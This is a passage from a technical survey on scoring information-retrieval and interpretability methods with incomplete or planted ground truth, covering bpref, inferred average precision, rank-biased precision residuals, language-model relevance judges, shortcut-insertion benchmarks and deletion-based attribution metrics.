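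The tau curve for bpref-10 was flatter than those for average precision, R-precision and precision at 10. In TREC-10, the noisiest collection, bpref-10's tau stayed above 0.9 until only about half the judgments remained. In TREC-8 it stayed above 0.9 until only about a quarter remained. The tau for precision at 10 dropped early and then levelled off. In TREC-10, precision at 10 had a slightly higher tau than bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the judgments remained. Buckley and Voorhees think precision at 10 had little information left to lose by then.

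The far ends of the curves are less informative. With 1% of the judgments kept, between 78% and 92% of the queries had only one relevant document left, and every metric is unstable with so few. The small number of relevant documents probably affects the results there more than the share of missing judgments does.

With full judgments, bpref-10 and average precision produced similar rankings, with tau at 0.93, 0.90 and 0.94 for the three collections, so bpref-10's stability did not come from measuring something unrelated to average precision. As judgments were removed, its average scores also changed more slowly than those of the other metrics, which fell steadily. In a real benchmark, some queries have more complete judgments than others, and a metric sensitive to missing judgments would give the more fully judged queries higher scores for that reason alone.

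The experiment removed judgments at random, but pooling does not leave documents unjudged at random. Buckley and Voorhees state that bpref would be valid for pooled judgments if, for a given system and rank, a relevant document were as likely to be in the pool as an irrelevant one. This is plausible for a system that resembles those that contributed to the pool, because it makes similar mistakes, many of which the assessors have already judged.

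A novel system may break the assumption in either direction. It gets no credit under bpref for finding relevant documents that no contributor found, and no penalty for making new kinds of mistakes. It could rank a hundred unjudged irrelevant documents above its first relevant one without lowering its bpref score.

Buckley and Voorhees offer some reassurance from TREC-8. Bpref and average precision agreed closely across all 124 systems, even though only 70 had contributed to the pool. However, the systems came from just 38 groups, and systems from the same group often return similar lists, so many of the other 54 may not have differed much from those that contributed. Buckley and Voorhees wanted more research before anyone relied on bpref to judge novel systems.

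### Estimating the missing part

In *Inferred AP*, Yilmaz and Aslam try to estimate what average precision would have been with complete judgments. They start from a random procedure whose expected score is average precision. It picks a true item at random, then picks a rank at random from 1 to that item's rank, and scores 1 if the item there is true and 0 if it is false.

With probability 1/k the second pick lands on the true item itself. Otherwise it lands somewhere above, where only some of the items have labels. Yilmaz and Aslam assume that the unlabelled items in the pool are true as often as the labelled ones above rank k, and that everything outside the pool is false. This gives

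expected precision at rank k = 1/k + (d/k) × (share of labelled items above k that are true),

where d is the number of items above k that are in the pool. Inferred average precision is the average of these values over the known true items, and a small correction covers cases where nothing above k has a label.

Suppose a true item is at rank 5, all four items above it are in the pool, and assessors have judged two of those four, one true and one false. The estimated precision at rank 5 is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2, or 0.6. Counting the two unjudged items as false would give 0.4.

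Yilmaz and Aslam ranked the TREC-8 systems using random samples of the judgments and compared these rankings with the ranking by average precision on the full set of judgments.

| Share of judgments kept | Tau, inferred average precision | Tau, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Inferred average precision ranks systems only slightly better than bpref-10, and the comparison is tilted in its favour. It equals average precision when every item is judged, while bpref-10 ranks the systems a little differently even with full judgments. Its advantage is clearer in estimating the scores themselves. With 10% of the judgments, its typical error was 0.03, compared with 0.15 for bpref-10, though bpref-10 was not designed to estimate average precision.

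A simpler fix is to delete the unjudged items from each list, renumber the rest and apply an ordinary formula. Researchers have tested these condensed lists on two collections from TREC and two from NTCIR, a similar campaign in Japan, removing judgments at random until 10% remained. Average precision and nDCG on condensed lists were consistently among the most robust metrics, both in preserving the order of systems and in detecting significant differences between them. Ordinary nDCG and bpref were in the middle, while ordinary average precision and rank-biased precision did worst.

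One likely reason is that bpref, like AUROC, gives little extra weight to the top of the list. With 50 true items, a false item at rank 1 lowers the score of a true item at rank 2 by only 0.02 under bpref, compared with 0.5 under average precision. Bpref also produced more spurious findings. On the Chinese NTCIR collection with 10% of the judgments, it detected 39 significant differences between systems, ten of which were absent with full judgments.

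When t1 is unjudged, B still scores higher than A, by 0.36 to 0.16 on inferred average precision and by 0.42 to 0.17 on average precision with condensed lists. Both methods rely on the errors from randomly missing labels averaging out over many lists, so they cannot recover the one label that decides a particular comparison.

### Reporting bounds instead

Rank-biased precision, which Moffat and Zobel introduced, makes it possible to report how much of the score is unknown. It assumes a reader who looks at the first item and moves on from each item to the next with probability p. The score is

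RBP = (1 − p) × (r₁ + r₂p + r₃p² + …),

where rᵢ is 1 if the item at rank i is true and 0 if it is false. With p = 0.5 the first item has a weight of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

An unjudged item adds either its full weight or nothing to the score. The total weight of the unjudged items is called the residual. The lowest possible score counts every unjudged item as false, and the highest is that score plus the residual.

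With p = 0.5 and full labels, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.22. When t1 is unjudged, A's score lies between 0.003 and 0.50 and B's between 0.09 and 0.22. A's wide interval is a useful sign that the verdict depends on the missing label, since A wins if t1 is true and B wins if it is false.

One method can be certain to win even when the score intervals overlap. With p = 0.8, which describes a more patient reader, A's score lies between 0.06 and 0.26 and B's between 0.18 and 0.31. But t1 is in both lists and must have the same label in each, and B wins whether t1 is true or false. Researchers should therefore compare the methods' scores under each possible set of labels instead of only checking whether the intervals overlap.

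The bounds can be very wide. In *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park narrows them by assuming that each unjudged item has the same probability of being relevant. If p is 0.8 and assessors have judged the top ten items of each list but not ranks 11 to 100, the residual is about 0.11. If each unjudged item has a 20% chance of being relevant, Park's formulas put the missing part of the mean score over 50 queries at about 0.021, give or take 0.004.

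That precision depends on the 20%, which is a guess. The right figure may also differ between systems, and would be higher for a system that finds what the others missed. Giving every system the same figure would bring back part of the bias. *Estimating measurement uncertainty for information retrieval effectiveness metrics* (Moffat, Scholer and Yang, 2018) instead uses the residuals to re-examine how reliable pooling is.

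### Language models as judges

Language models can now judge documents that people don't have time to judge. At TREC 2025, 12 groups submitted 46 runs (sets of search results) to one retrieval task. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), human assessors had time to judge only the three highest-priority runs from each group, on 22 queries. The organisers also had a group of language models judge relevance.

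Orderings based on such judgments often look very close to human ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports tau between 0.90 and 0.93 on two collections, using nDCG over the top ten and mean reciprocal rank. The metric also affects this agreement. On one of those collections, *NormasTCU* (2026) tested language-model judges with precision at 10 and found tau between 0.79 and 0.87. It attributes part of the instability to the small number of queries.

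A high tau can also hide disagreement about the best systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examined results from TREC 2024. Tau between human judgments and those of UMBRELA, an automatic judging tool, was 0.89 over 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20. Some of this drop is probably noise, because strong systems have similar scores and only 27 queries had human judgments.

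One TREC 2024 entry shows how a system can exploit an automatic judge. Its makers deliberately ranked the candidate documents using a language model's judgments of them. The entry came 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

Clarke and Dietz then re-ranked every system's results with UMBRELA's own labels to simulate what would happen if everyone did something similar. The results improved even by human judgment, so the labels contained real information. But tau between the automatic and human orderings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems now had automatic scores above 0.95 but human scores between 0.68 and 0.72, because a judge cannot detect errors that it shares with the system it is judging.

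Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that some systems moved more than 40 places when GPT-4's labels replaced human ones. They also looked at pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels. With equal numbers of queries and nDCG as the metric, 36% to 67% of those pairs, depending on the year, differed significantly under the model's labels. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the human and model labels covered different queries, and a second set of human-judged queries would also have produced some disagreement.

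A language model can also fill the gaps in a set of human judgments instead of replacing them all. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) removed the judgments that only one system had contributed, had a language model fill the gaps, and measured how far that system moved from its original rank. With GPT-3.5, systems with more gaps moved further. GPT-3.5 tends to give higher relevance labels than people do, so a system with more gaps gets more of these higher labels. They recommend using GPT-3.5 to judge the whole pool again, so that the same model judges every system's results. The resulting ordering of systems had a tau of 0.86 with the human ordering on one collection and 0.90 on the other.

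When Llama 3.1, a smaller model, filled in the missing judgments, systems stayed near their original ranks. Accurate labels are unlikely to explain this, because with the same kind of prompt, the model's agreement with human labels beyond chance was only 2% to 6% over the full collections.

Filling in missing judgments can even be worse than leaving them missing. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) had people judge the top three documents from each system and Llama 3.1 judge the rest of the top ten. They measured how well these judgments reproduced the significant and non-significant differences found with full human judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

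| Judgments used | TREC Deep Learning 2019 | TREC Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human top three only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gaps filled, no examples in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Gaps filled, relevant examples in the prompt (best result) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Without examples, the model's labels made matters worse on all three collections. With examples, they helped on two but still made matters worse on TREC-8, where the documents are longer. On longer documents, Otero and Parapar got better results by first having a model write out what counts as relevant for each query than by giving it examples.

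Several of these experiments used judges far weaker than current models, so newer judges should make fewer errors. But a judge that is more accurate on familiar documents could still be unfair to a new approach. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that language-model judges may penalise ranking methods that depart from the model's own standard of relevance. An experimenter who replaces pooling with such a judge may therefore exchange one bias against new methods for another.

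### What carries over to interpretability

Suppose researchers build an attribution benchmark by running five known methods, checking the top 100 items from each and counting every unchecked item as false. If all five methods use gradients, they may all rank the same kind of relevant item too low to be checked. A sixth method that ranks those items highly would score badly because the benchmark counts them as false. The same can happen when the labels come from a published circuit or a list of training documents that state a fact, since either may be incomplete.

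The most direct remedy is to add the new method's top items to the pool, check them and score every method again. This takes more work than reusing the old labels, but it treats the new method the same as the others. Benchmark designers can also use a check for pool bias from information retrieval, which removes the items that only one method contributed and measures how far that method falls. A large fall is a clear warning of bias, but a small fall is only weak evidence of fairness if the contributing methods are all variants of one idea.

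Residuals are easy to add to interpretability benchmarks because they need no new labels. A benchmark can report how much of each method's rank-biased precision depends on unchecked items, and whether labeling those items could change which method wins. This would be most informative for new methods, which are likely to have the most unchecked items near the top of their rankings.

Bpref and condensed lists are less suited to interpretability. They are reasonable when labels are missing at random, for instance because the experimenters ran out of time partway through a shuffled list. But if the labels come from earlier methods, both measures ignore a new method's unjudged discoveries along with its mistakes, so they do little to make the comparison fair.

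Inferred average precision needs a random sample of labelled items. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can sample from all the connections in a model, instead of from a pool of earlier findings, and test each one by ablation. The estimate would then not depend on what known methods had found. But if only 50 of 100,000 connections matter, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them, so researchers would need a very large sample or a way to oversample likely candidates and correct for the oversampling.

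Labels are harder to obtain than in retrieval, because nobody can judge a connection inside a network by reading it. Ablating the connection gives some evidence, but the result depends on the replacement value and on which other parts of the network are still in place. Two careful experimenters could therefore give the same connection different labels.

A language model can read a training document and judge whether it states a particular fact, but it can't tell from the text whether another model learned the fact from that document. Filling in the missing judgments with its answers would give a benchmark complete labels for relevance but still wouldn't measure the documents' influence on the other model.

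## Planted ground truth for input attributions

Experimenters can avoid much of this labelling problem by deciding beforehand what a model will rely on. They add a feature to the training data that reveals the correct label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check how highly each attribution method ranks it. Bastings and colleagues published such a protocol for text classifiers in 2021. Other researchers have planted features in tables, images and the prompts of large language models.

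### The shortcut protocol

The planted feature is a shortcut, a rule that a model learns from its training data but that would fail elsewhere. The film-review classifiers that read "3 out of 10" and ignored the prose had learned a natural one. The protocol has six steps:

1. Define a shortcut. In the simplest version, one made-up token (a word or piece of a word) fixes the label. A text with "#0" belongs to class 0, and a text with "#1" belongs to class 1.
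2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule, whatever the texts say. Add these synthetic examples to the original training data, and build a test set that contains nothing else.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Run both models on the synthetic test set. The first should score close to 100%, and the second should do no better than chance.
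5. Have each attribution method rank the tokens in every synthetic test example.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

Step 4 supplies the ground truth. The rest of a synthetic text carries no information about its label, so a model cannot reach 100% accuracy without using the inserted tokens. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every synthetic test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the shortcut types.

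Two harder shortcuts involve a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" version, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these pairs into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one special token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

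Each method is scored by precision at k and by mean rank. Precision at k is the fraction of the method's k top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens, where k is the number of shortcut tokens in the input. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked shortcut token. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 when the shortcut is a single token, or 2 when it is a pair.

### Two metrics, two winners

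Three datasets and three shortcut types gave nine test sets. SST2 contains short film-review sentences, IMDB contains reviews about ten times longer, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Both are far from current models, so the results are weak evidence about which method to use today, but they clearly show that a verdict can depend on the model and the metric.

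A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if each number moved slightly. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, can combine these gradient values into a single score for the token. With BERT, this score reached a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine test sets. But with the LSTM, its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six two-token sets, about what a method would get by finding only one token of each pair.

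Gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, showed the opposite pattern. It scored perfectly on all three single-token sets with the LSTM but never above 0.59 with BERT.

The choice of metric also mattered. The table shows two of the LSTM's test sets. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over steps from a baseline input to the real one. LIME deletes random words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

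| Method | Toxicity, ordered pair: precision | Mean rank | IMDB, token in context: precision | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.95 | 3 | 0.67 | 118 |
| Gradient times input | 0.88 | 5 | 0.35 | 212 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.78 | 20 | 0.71 | 112 |
| LIME, erasing words | 0.70 | 33 | 0.73 | 76 |
| Mean gradient | 0.60 | 21 | 0.27 | 123 |
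| L2 gradient | 0.56 | 13 | 0.50 | 22 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 36 | 0.01 | 161 |

On Toxicity, the mean gradient has slightly better precision than the L2 gradient but a much worse mean rank. Bastings and colleagues explain that a method can rank one shortcut token at the top and the other far down. If both methods always place at least one of the two tokens in the top two, the L2 gradient places both there in 12% of comments and ranks the second token about 15th in the rest. The mean gradient places both there in 20% of comments but ranks the second token about 26th in the rest. The averages would also fit other patterns, such as finding both tokens in some comments and neither in the others.

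The mean gradient might miss a token because positive and negative values cancel when averaged. A token with gradient values of 3 and −3 has a mean of 0, the same as a token that has no effect, but an L2 norm of 4.2.

Someone who will look at only two highlighted words should prefer the mean gradient here, but someone who wants to reconstruct the rule needs both tokens and would find the second one sooner with the L2 gradient. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline beats both on both metrics, so this reversal doesn't change which method ranks first.

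On IMDB, LIME has the best precision but the L2 gradient has by far the best mean rank, whereas on Toxicity the same method is best on both metrics. Kendall's tau between the two orderings of the six methods is 0.47 on both datasets, so it doesn't show whether the best method is the same under both metrics.

Gradient times input has a precision of 0.35 on IMDB, far above chance, yet its mean rank of 212 is worse than the 161 of a random order. A random mean rank of 161 implies texts of about 240 tokens, so the method ranks the last shortcut token close to the bottom on average. It probably gave that token a strongly negative score, as if the token counted against the prediction. Ranking by absolute score might have placed it near the top.

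All these results come from a single run and one checkpoint of each trained model. The difference between 0.60 and 0.56 on Toxicity could easily disappear with another training run, but the difference between mean ranks of 22 and 76 is less likely to be due to chance.

Step 4 also doesn't prove that a model uses both tokens of a two-token shortcut. Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut, so a model that used "#0" or "#1" and ignored the context token would still score 100%. The single tokens in ordinary training texts only encourage the model to learn the full rule. If the LSTM partly ignored the context token on IMDB, the L2 gradient correctly found only one token. On Toxicity, LIME put both tokens of the context shortcut in the top two almost every time, with a precision of 0.96, so the LSTM probably used both there. Testing the models on texts with only one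 of the tokens would show whether they use both.

### Known contributions in tables of numbers

A shortcut marks tokens as true or false, whereas the benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) gives every feature a contribution of known size. Each row of data has 20 numerical features and belongs to one of three classes. A formula computes the class from five or six of the features, and the rest are noise. The formula is linear in one dataset, sparse and nonlinear in another, and multiplies features together in the third.

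Katakam derives the true attributions from the formula. For the linear data, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. For the other two, it is the feature's value times the gradient of the formula. The benchmark compares a network's attributions with the true ones using Spearman correlation, the overlap between the true and predicted top k features, and noise mass, which is the share of total attribution that goes to noise features.

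The table gives the linear results, averaged over four runs, with ranks in brackets. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which multiplies each feature's value by a gradient filtered to keep the directions in which the model's output varies most. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing credit.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Top-k overlap | Noise mass (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
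| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (1) | 0.895 (2) | 0.066 (1) |
| LIME | 0.696 (2) | 0.915 (1) | 0.172 (3) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (3) | 0.801 (3) | 0.160 (2) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 (4) | 0.685 (4) | 0.245 (4) |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 (5) | 0.643 (5) | 0.299 (5) |

LIME ranks first, second or third depending on the metric. But its top-k overlap varied by about 0.05 between runs, which is more than its lead over AGOP-IxG. Its difference from SHAP on noise mass is also within the usual variation. The choice of dataset has a much clearer effect. LIME ranks last on all three metrics on both nonlinear datasets, as one might expect of a method that fits a linear model.

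Only noise mass clearly separates the top two methods on the linear data, and it suits AGOP-IxG, which was designed to filter out noisy directions. Like AUC-IoU, it depends on the size of the scores, so squaring every score can change noise mass without changing their ranking.

The definition of the true contribution can also favour a method. One of the formulas is x₀x₁ + x₂. If x₀x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.5, value times gradient gives 0.6 to both x₀ and x₁, which ranks them above x₂. With zero as the reference, Shapley values split the 0.6 equally, so x₀ and x₁ get 0.3 each and x₂ ranks first. AGOP-IxG and the benchmark both start from value times gradient, so SHAP can lose points for defining importance differently.

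The networks may also use some of the features that the benchmark counts as noise. Katakam added random errors to the labels, but the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, against about 85% on new rows of the nonlinear datasets. They may well have fitted the wrong labels by memorising details of the noise features. Katakam scores only correctly classified rows, because a model may use other features to reach a wrong answer, but it can also use them to reach a right one. So some of the 41% of attribution that SHAP placed on noise features in the sparse dataset may be accurate.

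Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets without known true contributions, one about income and one about credit-card default. For each method, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, trained a new model, and measured how much accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG, which had won seven of the nine comparisons on planted data, came last on the income data and third on the credit data. The order of the five methods also differed between the two datasets, with a tau of −0.2 between the two rankings.

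This contradicts the planted result less than it seems to, because the retraining test averages the attributions over all rows into a single ranking, while the planted test scores each row separately. The five methods also scored within 0.01 of each other on both real datasets, at about 0.4. Katakam concludes that the choice of method matters little for picking features overall, which seems right for these two datasets.

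### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *OpenXAI* (2022) uses four features, A to D, to illustrate an objection by Faber and co-workers. The labels depend on A and B, but the trained model relies on C and D, so a method that correctly reports C and D gets a bad score. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues more generally that a bad score may reflect a fault in the model instead of the method.

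In its image experiments, *XAI-Units* pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and trained a network to recognise the shapes. When shapes and backgrounds were evenly paired, integrated gradients put 95% of its attribution inside the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the network learned to use the background, and the figure fell to 53%. An experimenter who treated the shape as the ground truth in both cases would have wrongly blamed integrated gradients for the drop.

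Some benchmarks count attribution to a feature as a false positive even though a good model should use that feature. Suppose one measurement is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement, called a suppressor variable, doesn't predict the label by itself, but the model depends on it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests methods on images where background pixels can be suppressors, but only the pixels of a planted shape count as correct. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does the same and adds brain scans with artificial lesions.

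Counting suppressors as false makes more sense for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan indicate disease than for a developer who wants to know what the model computes. The whitening paper also reports earlier tests in which edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, sometimes beat attribution methods at finding the shapes, so those tests measured something other than faithfulness to the model.

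The shortcut protocol's accuracy checks address Faber's objection, at least for single tokens. By contrast, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) plants geometric shapes on crowded picture-book scenes and assumes that the model's decision regions match the shapes.

Another solution, proposed by *AttributionLab*, is to build the model by hand, so that nobody has to guess what training produced. But a hand-built model can exaggerate a method's weaknesses. In one *XAI-Units* test, some features cancel the effect of others. On the hand-built network, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175, while a method that samples Shapley values had an error of 0.055. On trained networks, the errors were 0.060 and 0.068 respectively, too close to tell the methods apart. *XAI-Units* suggests that the hand-built network may push its gradients to exactly zero when features conflict, while a trained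 network may spread the conflict over many neurons.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measure the ground truth on the trained model. They remove one part at a time, such as a wing, from silhouettes of cartoon birds and record how much the model's output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not new to the model.

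The metrics disagreed even with this ground truth. LIME came last of six methods on similarity, which measures the overlap between true and estimated importance, scoring 0.29 against 0.38 for integrated gradients. It came first on a variant of AUROC, with 0.93 against 0.51. LIME separated the bird from the background well but did not distribute importance correctly among the bird's parts.

Their test on tabular data again shows that the definition of true importance can determine which method ranks first. They lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and take the change in the output as that feature's true importance. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the plain gradient method should score well. It scored 0.98 on similarity, while the next best method scored 0.78.

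### Are planted cues too easy to find?

*XAI-Units* also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A method that deletes words one at a time scored 0.08 at finding the trigger, but 1.00 on a version of the model trained to obey the trigger more reliably. All five methods tested ranked in the same order on both versions, despite the large changes in scores.

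A planted cue that dominates the model may make every method look better than it would on a natural one. For this reason, Bastings and colleagues modelled their two-token shortcuts on natural cues such as "3", which means little in a review without "out of 10". These shortcuts were harder to find. With the LSTM, gradient times input fell from a perfect score on single tokens to 0.35 on IMDB's token in context. Bastings and colleagues also ran tests in which the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, and got very similar results.

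Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, still regard earlier planted shortcuts as extreme cases. They used the names of real actors instead of made-up tokens, and made them rare. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 77% to 44% if a review mentioned the actor associated with the wrong label. When names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

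Eshuijs and colleagues then compared how strongly three methods scored shortcut names and random names. Their own method traces the decisions of individual attention heads (components that move information between words) back to the input. It tied with LIME on AUROC, which considers only the order of the scores, but did best on Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' spread. A wider gap makes it easier to set a threshold from a few examples. However, they had designed their method after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, which probably gave it an advantage.

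*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how much a model depends on the planted cue by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images and training a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers depend more on the block, a faithful method should give less credit to the real content of the images. This tests whether attributions follow gradual changes in reliance, but averaging the attributions into one number per classifier discards the ranking.

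Planted ground truth doesn't show what else a model relies on. The shortcut protocol counts every word except the shortcut tokens as incorrect, so ranking "tedious" above a shortcut token lowers a method's score as much as ranking "the" there, even if "tedious" also influenced the model.

A test on a newer language model suggests that this omission can matter. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts with the needed facts inserted among distracting text. On all six tasks, its method recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the inserted sentences than a rival, FlashTrace. Three of the tasks asked for several values listed under one key, or label, and the other three asked for the values of several different keys. On the tasks with several keys, FlashTrace did better when the test was to remove the top-ranked words and measure how much less likely the model's response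 became. The response included the model's reasoning, which probably depended on the question and other parts of the prompt as well as on the inserted facts.

Failing a planted test is still strong evidence against a method. If gradient times input often misses the one token that determines BERT's answer, a developer has little reason to trust it with BERT on a subtler cue. Passing is weaker evidence, since gradient times input dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 on the LSTM. Planted ground truth is also useful for testing more than input attributions. InterpBench provides models with known circuits, and SynthSAEBench provides known features for SAEs to recover.

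## Scoring input attributions by removing features

Planted ground truth is available only for models that experimenters have built or trained for the test. For other models, researchers usually instead ablate the features that a method ranks highly. This works on almost any model and input, but the result depends on the order in which they remove the features and what they replace them with.

### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

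In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels of an image with a neutral value such as grey, reruns the model, and repeats with the next few pixels. The deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of pixels replaced. If a method has found the pixels that mattered, the curve falls early, so a small area under it is good. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the replacement value and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here the output should rise early, so a large area under the curve is good.

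*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) introduced a closely related score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in output:

AOPC = [(f(x) − f(x₁)) + (f(x) − f(x₂)) + … + (f(x) − f(x_L))] / (L + 1),

where x is the original input, xₖ is the input after k removals and L is the number of removals. Researchers then average the result over all test inputs. If they remove the most relevant features first, a high AOPC is good. They can also remove the least relevant features first, and then a low AOPC is good, because the model should not miss features that did not matter. This second test passes through the same altered inputs as insertion, in reverse order. The 2015 paper also proposes a combined score, the area between the two curves.

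The two orders can give different results even for a very simple model. Suppose a model scores how negative a film review is, and the review contains the words "tedious", "wooden", "slow" and "film". The model adds 0.6 if "tedious" or "wooden" is present, and nothing extra if both are. It adds 0.4 for "slow" and ignores "film". Method C ranks the words tedious, wooden, slow, film. Method D ranks them tedious, slow, wooden, film.

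| | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, most relevant first | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| D, most relevant first | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| C, least relevant first | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D, least relevant first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 |

C scores better when the most relevant words are removed first, because its top two words are the interchangeable ones and removing both eliminates that evidence. D scores better when the least relevant words are removed first, because its top two words are enough on their own to produce the full score. D also has the better combined score, 0.20 to C's 0.16. A reader has reason to prefer C for learning what the prediction depends on and D for finding a short list of words that fully supports it.

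A third score, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called "faithfulness", is the ordinary correlation between the method's scores and the changes in output when each feature is removed on its own. In the example, only removing "slow" changes the output, since either "tedious" or "wooden" is enough to keep it the same when the other is removed. If both methods give their words scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, C's correlation is −0.26 and D's is 0.26. Both correlations are lower because the methods put "tedious" first, although "tedious" and "wooden" together are the model's strongest evidence.

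Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing a method's top features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the output responds to random alterations. They argue that the choice of criterion has to be justified by how the explanation will be used, and apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting determined some, but not all, of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure.

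### One network, opposite rankings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested these scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small image classifier to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They then compared four attribution methods: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient at each pixel), gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer). As a control, they added an edge detector, which only highlights outlines in the image.

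The experiment removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of 10,000 test images by replacing them with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

| Order of removal | Replacement | Best by AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Average colour | Gradient times input |
| Most relevant first | Random colours | SHAP |
| Least relevant first | Either | Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition |

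When the least relevant pixels were removed first, SHAP came third and gradient times input last, roughly the reverse of the ranking when the most relevant pixels were removed first. A researcher who had run only this test would have ranked a method that uses no information about the network among the best.

Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition both give low scores to large areas of even colour. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that both methods do well when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first because painting those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. They suggest that both do badly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first because painting over an edge in a single colour changes its contrast but leaves its shape visible. Random colours break up the edge, and both methods did score better with them.

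The second explanation concerns the negative scores that gradient times input and SHAP give to pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class. A test that removes the least relevant pixels first starts with these. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images, so it could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or less, both methods beat a random order.

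The correlation-based score averaged close to zero for every method, and the order of the methods again changed with the replacement colour, although the edge detector did come last each time. Tomsett and colleagues computed the score from 100 randomly chosen pixels because testing every pixel would have taken too long.

They also asked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next, and measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing. It treats each image as a judge who ranks the methods:

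alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement between judges) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The study's highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with 100 removals, the most relevant pixels removed first, and the average colour as the replacement. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and without it alpha fell to 0.37. Alpha was 0.13 with random colours and never exceeded 0.18 for the correlation-based score.

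When alpha is low, the method that ranks best on average may well not be the best one for the next image, which matters to someone who has to act on one explanation. The average ranking itself is not uncertain, because the averages over 10,000 images were very precise. Part of the disagreement between images could also be genuine, since one method may explain frogs better and another ships, and alpha cannot distinguish this from a fault in the metric.

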